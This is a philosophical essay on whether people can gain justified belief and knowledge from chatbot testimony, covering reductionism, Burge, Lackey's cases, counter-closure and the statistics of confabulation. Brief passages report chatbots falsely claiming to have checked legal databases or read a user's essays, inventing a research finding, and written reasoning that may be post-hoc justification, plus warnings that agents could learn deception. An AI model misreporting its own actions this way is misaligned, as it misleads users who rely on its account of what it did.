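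Even a strict reliabilist, for whom only the share of true outputs matters and not whose word they are, must decide which class of outputs to count. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* proposes classing outputs by how information reaches the system and how errors get corrected. The class "replies from a chatbot that answers medical questions" includes both replies based on a current guideline and replies to questions that can't be answered without examining the patient. A high score on questions about guidelines would give a patient little reason to believe the chatbot's verdict on a lump that nobody has examined.

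## Default trust or earned trust

Few users know how often a chatbot is right about the kind of question they are asking, and philosophers disagree about whether they need to know. The disagreement began over human speakers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller in a new country asks someone on the street where her hotel is, and he tells her it is three blocks down the road. She knows nothing about him, yet it seems reasonable for her to believe him. She could also have got the same answer from a chatbot she had never used.

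### Reductionism

Reductionism is the view that testimony justifies belief only when the hearer has positive reasons to trust it that do not ultimately rest on more testimony. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) quotes his remark that "no species of reasoning" is more common or more useful than reasoning from what others report. But Hume thought people rely on witnesses only because experience has shown that the facts usually match the reports. The main argument for reductionism is that a lower standard would make people gullible, because it would let them believe a random blogger merely because they had no reason to doubt him.

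Global reductionists require hearers to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that hearers could never collect enough such reasons. Someone who wants to confirm what Alice said may need Bill's word for it, then Carly's word that Bill is reliable, and so on. Nobody has time to check more than a little history or medicine in person. Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied to be judged as a whole, since people may be very reliable about what music they like and much less so about politics.

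Fricker defends a local version, on which the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. As DuVall explains, Fricker asks the hearer to look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what he did. A friend who reports seeing flying saucers may be joking, deluded or right, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent. Critics reply that hearers often lack the evidence for this too. A three-year-old cannot assess her parents' reliability, and some psychological research suggests that adults are poor at spotting false testimony. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement. Tim Kenyon argues that the setting provides evidence even about a stranger. For example, the traveller could reason that a passer-by probably knows the area and gains nothing by misleading her.

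She cannot reason in the same way about the chatbot. The same sentence could come from the hotel's web page or the training texts, or the model could have made it up, so she cannot tell which explanation is best unless the reply includes a link. But she can test the chatbot first, as often as she likes, by asking for directions in her home town. Much of what people know about chatbots comes from news reports and friends. A reductionist can count that knowledge as support only if it eventually rests on something other than testimony.

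### Anti-reductionism

Anti-reductionism is the view that a hearer may believe testimony by default unless there is a defeater. Thomas Reid argued in the eighteenth century that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and has given them some sense of when not to believe them. If he was right, testimony is as basic a source of justification as perception, so people need not prove that a speaker is reliable before believing her, just as they need not prove that their eyes are reliable before believing what they see. Anti-reductionism also explains how children and travellers can learn from people they cannot assess.

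Tyler Burge gave the view an influential modern form in 1993. His acceptance principle gives people a general right to accept what others present to them as true, unless they have a reason not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* sets out his argument in three steps:

1. Speech and writing are signs of thoughts that can be true or false.
2. Such thoughts are a sign of a rational source.
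3. People can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

Burge calls this right an entitlement. A person can have an entitlement without being able to cite any reasons (*Cognition through Understanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, the entitlement still rests on an ability to learn from others that is reliable in normal conditions, although the hearer does not have to show that it is reliable.

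Opponents say that default trust is gullible. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It seems to be written in English and to describe how hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but believing it seems irrational, because he doesn't know whether aliens use these words as people do or whether they tell the truth. Some anti-reductionists answer that hearers must also stay alert to defeaters.

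A person who had never heard of chatbots would be in a similar position to the finder of the notebook. Most users have heard that chatbots make things up, and that warning is a defeater if they do so often enough on questions like the user's. The traveller knows that strangers sometimes lie or make mistakes, but still believes the passer-by. So an anti-reductionist has to ask how often the chatbot is wrong about such questions, much as a reductionist would. The two views differ most over users who have never heard the warning, such as young children.

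On one hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough reason to make belief not irrational, if the speaker is reliable. DuVall applies reductionism, anti-reductionism and a hybrid view to language models and concludes that none supports the immediate trust many people place in these systems. The hybrid view may be more favourable to such trust than DuVall allows. Someone who has had a few good answers about directions from a chatbot has a weak reason to believe the next one, and that may be enough if the chatbot is reliable about directions.

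### Whether the grounds of default trust carry over

Reid's argument relies on a shared human nature, but a chatbot can trigger people's disposition to believe without having the matching disposition to tell the truth. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, note that ChatGPT's replies used "I" and appeared word by word, almost as if a person were writing them. They add that people tend to trust a chatbot more the more human it seems. Learning from text by mostly truthful people may give a model something like the disposition to tell the truth, but training that rewards agreeableness can weaken it. People may also fail to recognize when not to trust a chatbot, because they learned to judge trustworthiness from faces, voices and hesitations.

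Another possible ground is a norm of truthfulness, which human speakers often follow even when lying would benefit them. Developers try to train a similar norm into their models. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report notable progress but call the results somewhat limited and brittle. They also warn that AI systems dealing with one another might learn that deception is the best way to reach their goals. On Burge's account, it should not matter whether truthfulness comes from conscience or training, as long as the source is reliable in normal conditions. But normal conditions are hard to identify for a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to legal research.

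Burge defends default trust on the ground that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Until recently, almost every intelligible paragraph came from a person. People who deny that chatbots think will now reject that inference. Those who accept that chatbots think can still deny that a rational source can be expected to tell the truth, because it may have good reason to lie. In *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, Batoon answers this objection by arguing that it is never rational to assert a lie. Even if that is true of people, it may not be true of a system trained to reach a goal.

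Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, notes that on Burge's account a hearer can have the entitlement even when nobody has said anything, for example if she vividly hallucinates a voice. So a hotel guest who thinks the receptionist is answering her messages may be entitled to believe a chatbot's reply, even if chatbots assert nothing. She would not gain knowledge by testimony, because that requires a real source who knows. She could also lose her entitlement if she learns that a chatbot wrote the reply. Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, rests the entitlement on a connection between assertion, reason and truth, and she would then have to ask whether that connection holds for chatbots.

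### Burge on computer proofs

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Burge extended default trust to some machines. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s by having a computer work through 1,834 cases, a calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem therefore rests on the observed reliability of carefully written programs, which would make the computer much like any other scientific instrument.

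Burge disagreed. He thought that the program, like memory, was a resource for reasoning, and that people may believe what they get from such resources, other things being equal. For example, a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday may use it today without first testing her memory. A thermometer is different, because someone who reads it is doing more than reasoning.

Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept Burge's argument but deny that it covers language models. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done by hand, and they could in principle have said at any moment which case it was checking and how. Suppose instead that a neural network had learned from examples to recognise maps that need only four colours, and had made no mistakes in testing. Its output on the 1,834 cases would strongly support the theorem. But nobody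 could say how it had classified any of them, so nobody could treat its work as human reasoning carried out by machine. On this view, a language model has to earn trust through its record, unless it writes out a proof that people or a transparent program can check.

Transparency cannot be the whole explanation, because memory is opaque too. The mathematician does not know how her brain retrieves the lemma. Duede and Davey could reply that memory is part of her own reasoning, and Burge argues that nobody could reason over time without it. People can reason without a chatbot, so the comparison with memory gives them little reason to trust one by default.

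Burge originally held that testimony can provide a priori knowledge, which does not depend on the senses for its support. He later gave this up because hearers have to perceive the speaker's words. The same objection seems to apply to a mathematician who reads a result on a printout. But Burge kept the default right to believe what others say, which matters more here.

### Five strategies for judging a source

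If users cannot trust chatbots by default, they need a way to tell when to believe them. Magnus asks whether he could trust a chatbot even as much as he trusts an online shop's website, which he believes without checking when it lists a product as out of stock. He examines five strategies that people use to judge claims they find online. He submitted the paper in November 2023, and some of his premises no longer hold.

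People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such an authority, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world. He compares it to a program that learned chess from records of games mixed with chatter about chess. The program might play decently but would sometimes make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. He also gives the example of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

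Chatbots can now use search and other tools. Magnus writes that accurate quotation requires an ordinary database look-up, which a chatbot connected to a database can now request. Models have also produced new proofs, which is hard to explain if their outputs merely resemble correct mathematics. But a system that has a tool may not use it, as Amanda Guinzburg found when ChatGPT falsely told her it was reading her essays.

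Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the language of a subject while learning its content. Magnus argues that this link does not hold for chatbots, since their training makes them sound like experts whether or not they are right. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may read just as well as the correct answers.

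A third strategy is to ask whether the claim is plausible. Magnus thinks this works only for rejecting claims. He asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The names don't match, so a reader can see that this is wrong without knowing the thesis. A plausible claim is harder to judge, because it deserves more belief when someone asserts it than when someone is guessing, and Magnus holds that chatbots do not indicate which they are doing. Newer systems can give some signals of confidence, but Marchal and colleagues report that current models still often mix up established fact, inference, opinion and speculation.

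In the fourth strategy, calibration, a person checks a source against what she already knows and, if it does well, trusts it on the rest. This makes sense with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the listener's does. It failed when Magnus tried it on ChatGPT. When he asked directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, the chatbot replied that it had no information. But when he first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, it answered well and then made up several paragraphs about the thesis. A chatbot with web search might now find the few papers that use the name, but calibration would still be risky, because the facts users already know tend to be widely documented, and a model is most likely to get those right.

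The last strategy, sampling, is to believe only what several sources agree on. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little. A person who also consults traditional sources has little need for the chatbot, and checking takes time. This argument does not account for people who use chatbots to find traditional sources. If a reply links to three hospitals' pages, the user can open them and check whether they agree. Marchal and colleagues note that the latest research agents also compare sources themselves, but a user who relies on that comparison has to trust that the agent did it properly.

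Magnus concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, which is close to what a reductionist demands. He does not claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy, since people may combine these strategies or use others. He notes that Wikipedia gained people's trust partly by adopting policies that made false information harder to add, but he finds it unclear what similar changes would look like for chatbots.

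The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more optimistic. In a co-written 2022 article, he called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" but also said it could be useful. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* that by October 2026 he was comparing chatbots to Wikipedia and arguing that search, document retrieval and data analysis were making them more reliable. He thinks people may be using them as a default source of facts within a decade, though he considers this neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable.

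### Why a track record is hard to carry over

A record of correct answers is the most obvious way to earn trust. Magnus doubts that a single percentage can summarise a chatbot's record, because the error rate depends on the system, the topic and the wording of the question. Developers also change their systems between major updates. If a chatbot stops giving a well-known wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the developer may have fixed only that answer.

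Evidence from medicine supports him on the effects of topic and wording. ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* describes a Pennsylvania State University study in which 34 participants submitted 212 real health questions. The chatbots' answers were accurate in 76.2% of cases. They did better in obstetrics, gynaecology and ear, nose and throat medicine than in neurology, dermatology and internal medicine, so a patient with a rash who relied on the overall figure would probably overestimate the chatbot's accuracy. Moderately detailed prompts produced the most accurate answers.

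A user who divides a chatbot's track record by topic soon has too little evidence about each one. Suppose she has checked 20 answers and all were right. A source that is right only 86% of the time would get 20 in a row about 5% of the time, so she has some reason to think her chatbot does better. But if the answers covered four topics equally, she has only five for each, and a source that is right 55% of the time would get five in a row about as often. If the developer then replaces the model, she may have to start checking again.

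Figures are still useful despite these difficulties, but they need to be narrower. Testers can ask thousands of questions on one topic, vary the wording and report which version they used. The user then has to take the testers' word for the results. A strict reductionist would say that the user needs independent reasons to trust the testers before their results can help her.

### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

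Even a good record may not be enough to justify trust in an AI system if nobody can explain how it works. In a recent exchange, Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI system if they have a sound inductive basis. Fan replies that such systems are too opaque to be objects of trust. Robertson defends Baron, arguing that his case is stronger than Fan allows.

Whether a good record is enough to justify trusting an AI system depends partly on what trust means. If trust is an attitude that others can betray, neither a good record nor an explanation of how an AI system works would make the system a suitable object of trust. If trust means believing an output without checking it, a good record can justify trust without an explanation, as AlphaFold's seems to. But an explanation could reveal that a new case differs from the tested ones, so people without an explanation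 need tests on a wider range of cases.

### Conditions for warranted trust

Marchal and colleagues propose three conditions that an AI agent should meet before people trust it as a source of knowledge. They write mainly about agents that pursue questions with little human supervision, but most of their proposal also applies to chatbots.

The first condition is that others can demonstrate the system's competence. Experts would set a minimum standard for each field and test the system against it before wide release. The system should also keep its answers up to date and consistent. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should revise what it reports about the views of the Catholic Church. It should be able to assess other sources too, including other AI agents.

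The second is falsifiability, meaning that people can examine the system's claims and show when they are wrong. On request, the system should give its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would overturn its conclusion. This account must accurately describe how the system reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues warn that the written reasoning of current models can be a plausible justification for an answer the model had already reached.

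The third condition is behaviour that would count as intellectual virtue in a person, such as truthfulness, openness about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise a view. Marchal and colleagues require the system to behave in these ways reliably, whatever its internal states. This avoids the dispute over whether chatbots can be sincere, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks trust requires a source who can be motivated by the hearer's need.

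Marchal and colleagues also want institutions that do for AI what peer review and professional penalties do for human experts. One proposal is a secure digital credential that shows who developed an agent, which version of a model it runs on and the main data used to train it. Since versions change, this would help a user see whether a published test result applied to the system she was using.

Marchal and colleagues work for an AI developer and so have an interest in people trusting AI, but they admit that current models fall short. Their conditions are also hard for users to apply, because the traveller cannot measure a chatbot's competence or honesty from one reply. She can still make some use of falsifiability. If the reply links to the hotel's page and mentions that the chain has a second hotel across town, she can compare the address with her booking before she starts walking.

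## Whether a source that knows nothing can give knowledge

A passer-by who directs a traveller to her hotel usually knows where it is. Many philosophers doubt that a chatbot knows anything. If they are right, an influential view of testimony seems to imply that a chatbot cannot give her knowledge of the way, however often its directions are correct.

### The transmission view

On the transmission view, a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. The basic thought, as Carter and Nickel explain in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is that nobody can give what they don't have. Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, reconstructs the view's appeal. Testimony seems to work like memory, which preserves knowledge but does not create it. Elizabeth Fricker adds that someone who trusts a speaker takes her to be expressing knowledge,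 so if she has none, the trust rests on a mistake. The view also explains why a hearer who is right without checking isn't just lucky, since the speaker's knowledge connects the report to the truth.

Applied to AI, the view leads to a simple argument:

1. A hearer gains knowledge by testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge.
2. Knowing something requires believing it, and AI systems have no beliefs.
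3. So nobody gains knowledge by testimony from an AI system.

Philosophers who think that machines have beliefs will reject the second premise. The transmission view also applies only to testimony, so the argument does not rule out learning from a machine in other ways. A father can learn his child's temperature from a thermometer even though it knows nothing, and someone with good evidence that a chatbot is reliable could gain knowledge from it in the same way. The argument matters most for people who take a chatbot's word as they would take a person's, without such evidence.

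### The teacher and the liar

Jennifer Lackey argues that the transmission view is false even for human speakers. In her best-known case, Stella, a creationist, teaches biology to a fourth-grade class. She admits that the evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution and that her own view rests on faith. She thinks teachers should present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her and seem to know it. Stella does not know it, because she does not believe it, so her pupils have learned something from her that she does not know herself.

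In his review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, Paul Faulkner (2009) replies that Stella passes on what biologists know, and that it is enough for someone in the chain of testimony to have the knowledge. This weaker version of the transmission view might also let the man with the lump gain knowledge from his chatbot, since doctors knew that a painless lump can be cancer and wrote the texts the reply draws on. It would not cover claims that nobody knew before.

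Carter and Nickel designed a case against the weaker version. A physics theory predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and observing it would be compelling evidence against a religious doctrine. Three excellent physicists who accept the doctrine look for the particle, expecting to find nothing. One of them observes it and sends a paper to *Nature*, and the other two referee the paper and replicate the result. All three keep their faith, so none of them believes that the particle exists. Stella, who doesn't believe it either, then teaches the result to a physics class. If her students now know that the particle exists, they are the first people in the chain who do. Burge had defended the weaker version but, according to Carter and Nickel, later accepted that cases of this type refute it.

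Robert Audi objects that Stella's pupils may not have gained knowledge from her testimony. If she would teach anything the school required, she could easily have told them something false, so they don't know that what she taught them is true. If they have independent reasons to think the school teaches only truths, their knowledge does not come from testimony alone. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) answers that Stella would not teach that the Earth is flat, because she considers it her duty to follow the best available evidence.

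That answer is harder to give for a chatbot. When Malfatti asked ChatGPT to help her persuade her friends that the Earth is not round, it produced four arguments that flat-Earthers use, with a warning that scientific evidence did not support them. A developer can also retrain a chatbot to be more agreeable. Whether Audi's objection succeeds against a particular chatbot therefore depends on how stable its accuracy is.

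In Lackey's second case, Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake each animal for the next one on a list that begins with deer, horse and cow. A surgeon then alters the lesion so that whenever she sets out to report one animal, she names the one before it on the list. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but tells people it is a deer. Her beliefs about these animals are always wrong, but her reports are always right because the two errors cancel out. Lackey concludes that people can learn from Bertha which animals are nearby.

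Faulkner agrees that Bertha's hearers can gain knowledge from what she says, but only by treating her like a thermometer and relying on her record. He denies that this is knowledge by testimony, because in normal testimony people tell others what they believe. Yu also finds this case less convincing than Stella's and prefers a third, in which doctors have repeatedly warned Millicent that she suffers from severe illusions, although her eyesight is fine. She sees a tree, ignores the warnings and tells a friend who has never heard them that there is a tree. The warnings are a defeater for Millicent's belief but not for her friend's, so the friend can know that the tree is there even though Millicent does not.

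Yu argues well that Millicent's case is the cleanest counterexample to the transmission view, but it is also the least relevant to AI. It shows that a speaker's defeater need not affect the hearer. Because Millicent has a true belief, which she formed by looking at the tree, her case does not show that a source with no beliefs can give knowledge. Stella and Bertha are closer to a chatbot, since neither believes what she tells people.

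### Learning from words

Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words rather than her beliefs. On her account, what the speaker states must be reliable, and the hearer must have reasons for accepting it. She illustrates the need for reliability with Fred, whose trustworthy friend Helen tells him that Pauline is an expert on birds, but Pauline is hopeless on the subject. Fred reasonably believes what Pauline tells him about the albatross, but he doesn't gain knowledge. Someone whose well-informed colleague recommends a chatbot for identifying birds is in the same position if the chatbot is bad at it.

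Faulkner objects that Lackey has in effect become a reductionist, because she treats what people say as one more sign from which hearers can draw conclusions. Their dispute matters little to a chatbot user, because both philosophers require the hearer to have reasons, and both allow that the hearer can learn from a reliable source that lacks the knowledge itself. They disagree about whether to call the result testimonial knowledge.

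In *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, Jäger and Shackel use probabilities to argue against the transmission view, pointing out that the effect of testimony depends on what the hearer thought beforehand. Suppose that knowledge requires a confidence of at least 0.95, and that a speaker who is only 0.9 confident that a bridge is closed tells a hearer that it is. The hearer already thought this 0.8 probable, and she thinks the speaker is nine times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule raises her odds from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97, so she passes the threshold even though the speaker does not. A defender of the transmission view can reply that she did not rely on the testimony alone.

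### Counter-closure

The transmission view belongs to a family of "counter-closure" principles. According to the version for inference, someone who comes to know a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must know the premise. Baggio argues in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* that such principles do not prevent AI from giving people knowledge or understanding.

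Baggio begins with knowledge inferred from a premise that isn't itself known. In an example from Warfield, a man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his expensive watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58 and infers that he is not late. It is really 2:57. His premise is false, so he doesn't know it, but he surely knows that he is not late. Baggio explains that if the man had discovered the error, he could have relied instead on the premise that it was about 2:58.

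In another case, a student sees her classmate Nogot driving a Ford that he claims to own, and infers that someone in the class owns a Ford. She is right, but only because another classmate, Havit, owns one. If she learned that the car wasn't Nogot's, she would have no other grounds for her conclusion, so it isn't knowledge.

Both patterns can occur with chatbots. If a chatbot gives the length of a walk as 11.8 km when it is 12.1 km, a user may still know that she can finish before dark. But a chatbot might also support a true claim about a medicine with a clinical trial that it made up. A user who believes the claim only because of that trial is like the student, since she would have no reason left to believe it if she learned that the trial was invented.

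Baggio's example for testimony is an imagined medical program, HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no doctor can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history. The program suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors review the output, form beliefs about his condition and eventually confirm the diagnosis. Baggio argues that the program, like Stella, conveys reliable information without believing it, and that people learn from it.

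An obvious objection is that the doctors learned the diagnosis from the test. Baggio replies that they would probably not have ordered the test without the program, and that they had a basic understanding of Tom's condition before the result arrived. But the program had suggested only that Tom might have the syndrome. Until the result came back, the doctors had a promising hypothesis, which they could also have reached by a lucky guess.

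Baggio's other example, AlphaFold, is better. Biologists knew the physical principles of protein folding but could not in practice work out the shapes of many proteins. When a biologist justifiably believes one of AlphaFold's predictions before anyone has measured the protein, she may be the first to know its shape.

The biologist relies on her knowledge of AlphaFold's record as well as on the prediction. Baggio discusses a similar point about human speakers, which arises because reductionists think that hearers always rely partly on background beliefs about the speaker. He suggests that such beliefs need not count as a separate basis. If they do, counter-closure principles do not rule out the biologist's gaining knowledge, because those principles cover only people who rely on a single source.

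Baggio also argues that HealthBot-X can testify. Doctors can judge how well a heart performs its function without blaming it for failing, and people can judge an AI system's outputs in the same way. A thermometer also has a function, so this standard is easy to meet. Baggio adds that a source's competence must come from learning processes that track the truth, which excludes thermometers but might include a program that only outputs the probability that a mole is a melanoma. He doesn't need to show that HealthBot-X testifies to show that people can learn from AI, because the transmission view applies only to testimony.

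### Understanding

A biologist can know from AlphaFold what shape a protein has without understanding why it folds that way. Malfatti and Baggio assume that to understand something, a person must know a correct explanation of it and fit that explanation into a coherent view of the subject. Malfatti notes that if knowing the explanation were enough, an accurate enough chatbot could obviously provide understanding.

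According to the counter-closure principle for understanding, a speaker must understand something for another person to come to understand it solely from that speaker. Malfatti's counterexample is Lilith, who teaches the science of climate change accurately but privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. Malfatti and Baggio hold that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she does not accept the theory as an account of the world. Others may think that someone who can explain the theory and draw new conclusions from it does understand climate change. If so, Lilith passes on understanding that she has, and her case does not show whether a source without understanding can give it to others.

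Malfatti thinks that helping people understand also takes what she calls epistemic empathy, the ability to see a subject from the learner's point of view. To test ChatGPT, she told it she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance and found it weird. Without being asked, it gave three possible explanations (a migrating flock that had strayed, an escape from captivity and a deliberate release) and suggested whom she could ask. It also wrote a version for a four-year-old. Malfatti was impressed, though she stresses that behaving like an empathetic teacher does not make ChatGPT one. She judged the replies herself and did not test whether they improved anyone's understanding.

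In Malfatti's example of good teaching, a teacher connects the flamingos with the mild winter and with parrots the class had seen in the schoolyard. ChatGPT had no information about the parrots. But even with such a teacher, pupils have to grasp the connections themselves, and a pupil who doesn't may only be able to repeat even a perfect explanation. A source without understanding may therefore still help a learner who does grasp the connections. Stuart similarly observes in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that people can apparently use AI systems to reach new understanding even though the systems are opaque.

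### Answers without evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that nothing in how a language model picks its next token separates true continuations from false ones. Human judgement draws on perception, memory, goals, causal reasoning and a sense of one's own uncertainty, and the world and other people keep correcting it. They use the word "epistemia" for when plausible language replaces evaluation. A search engine used to return documents for the user to compare, but a chatbot gives her one finished answer, so she feels she knows something without having judged anything. They hold that this is harmful even when the answer is true.

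The traveller who believes a passer-by does not evaluate much either. If she had to evaluate more for her belief to be justified, most testimony would not justify belief. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that the passer-by has formed his own judgement, which a model cannot do. They would then need something like the transmission view for justification, on which a source that has not evaluated a claim cannot give anyone a justified belief in it. Stella is not a counterexample, because she has weighed the evidence for what she teaches. Bertha is a better one, because she never evaluates the reports she ends up making, yet people who know her record can justifiably believe them.

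Quattrociocchi and colleagues also leave out a good deal in their description of language models. Automatic checks in post-training reward correct answers, and Anthropic found in tests that its models decline some questions. An output such as "I'm not sure" is useful to the user if the model produces it mainly when its answer would have been wrong, even if, as they hold, there is no inner signal of confidence behind the words.

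Search and other tools have been called "partial mitigations", which make answers more convincing without giving the system any understanding. This is a fair description of search. The people who wrote a hospital's web page have evaluated what they wrote, but a user who reads only the chatbot's version has checked no more than she would have without the search, and the link may make her more confident.

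Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that generative systems have no internal place where claims can be tested or withdrawn. This criticism is less fair to systems that run code. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for the average of 400 receipts. The model writes a short program and ordinary software runs it, so the result depends on arithmetic, not on which number sounds likely. If the program crashes, the software returns an error message and the model can rewrite the program. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the software does the testing, not the model, but the shopkeeper relies on both. She still has to ask whether the model chose the right calculation, because a program that wrongly counted refunds as sales would also run without an error.

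Computer-checked proofs are the clearest exception. A proof checker rejects a proof with a gap, however well the proof reads. If the theorem is new and the formal statement captures it, a mathematician who has good reason to trust the checker can come to know something nobody knew before, even if neither the model that wrote the proof nor the checker knows anything. She may still not understand why the theorem is true.

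The argument about epistemia is stronger when a chatbot answers from its parameters alone and the user cannot easily check the reply. People tend to treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock-trial study in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible. They propose that developers and organisations disclose what a system did not do for a given answer, such as check sources or track its uncertainty. The man with the lump could then see whether his chatbot had looked anything up before answering.

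## Knowledge from a source that sometimes confabulates

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper actually analysed poems about environmental change that people wrote at workshops for two community groups. It did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary read well, and Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his. The lawyers fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented had no such prior knowledge to alert them.

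A confabulation is a false output that the system made up but stated in the same way as a true one. A reader who believes a confabulated summary of a paper has a false belief, and so doesn't have knowledge. It is harder to say whether she has knowledge if she asks the same system about a different paper and believes an accurate summary given in the same confident tone.

### Why models make things up

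OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" for any false answer that a model gives confidently. This includes confabulation, but also common myths repeated from the training text. OpenAI was summarising a paper of the same name by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who trace these errors to pretraining and to the way developers test their models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

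Nothing about a person's name indicates a birthday, so a model can get the date only from text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues work out what this means for a base model, even if everything in its training text is true. They compare producing true sentences with the easier task of sorting sentences into true and false. Any base model can do the sorting, if one counts a sentence as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. When half the sentences to be sorted are true and half are random falsehoods:

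error rate in producing sentences ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting them − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable responses and E the number of false ones. For a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are acceptable and 364 dates are false, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. So if a model misclassifies 10% of sentences about birthdays, at least about 19% of the sentences it produces about them will be false.

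Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many facts of this kind a model will lack, using Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, including 20 species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not on her list is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no such statistical reason for errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear several times.

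Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because a model receives tokens rather than letters. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted correctly. Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the text of his paper. If he did, the real findings were in the model's input, so rarity in the training text cannot explain the 27%.

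### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training reduces confabulation and could in principle teach a model to reply "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not happened because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined marked responses only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

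Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and to take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering earns a positive score on average only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which is greater for a wrong dose of medicine than for a wrong quiz answer. Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical for a general test, so they settle for openly stated thresholds, even if these are somewhat arbitrary.

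Some researchers think confabulation is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But a model that can't give the right answer can decline to answer instead of giving a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

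### Whether a true answer is knowledge

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he does not know it.

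A chatbot user is in Smith's position when the model guesses right. Suppose a student asks for the birthday of a minor poet. The model has no information about the date and answers 4 March, which happens to be right. If the chatbot has answered hundreds of her questions well, she may be justified in believing this answer. But nothing connects the answer with the day the poet was born, so very few philosophers would say she knows it.

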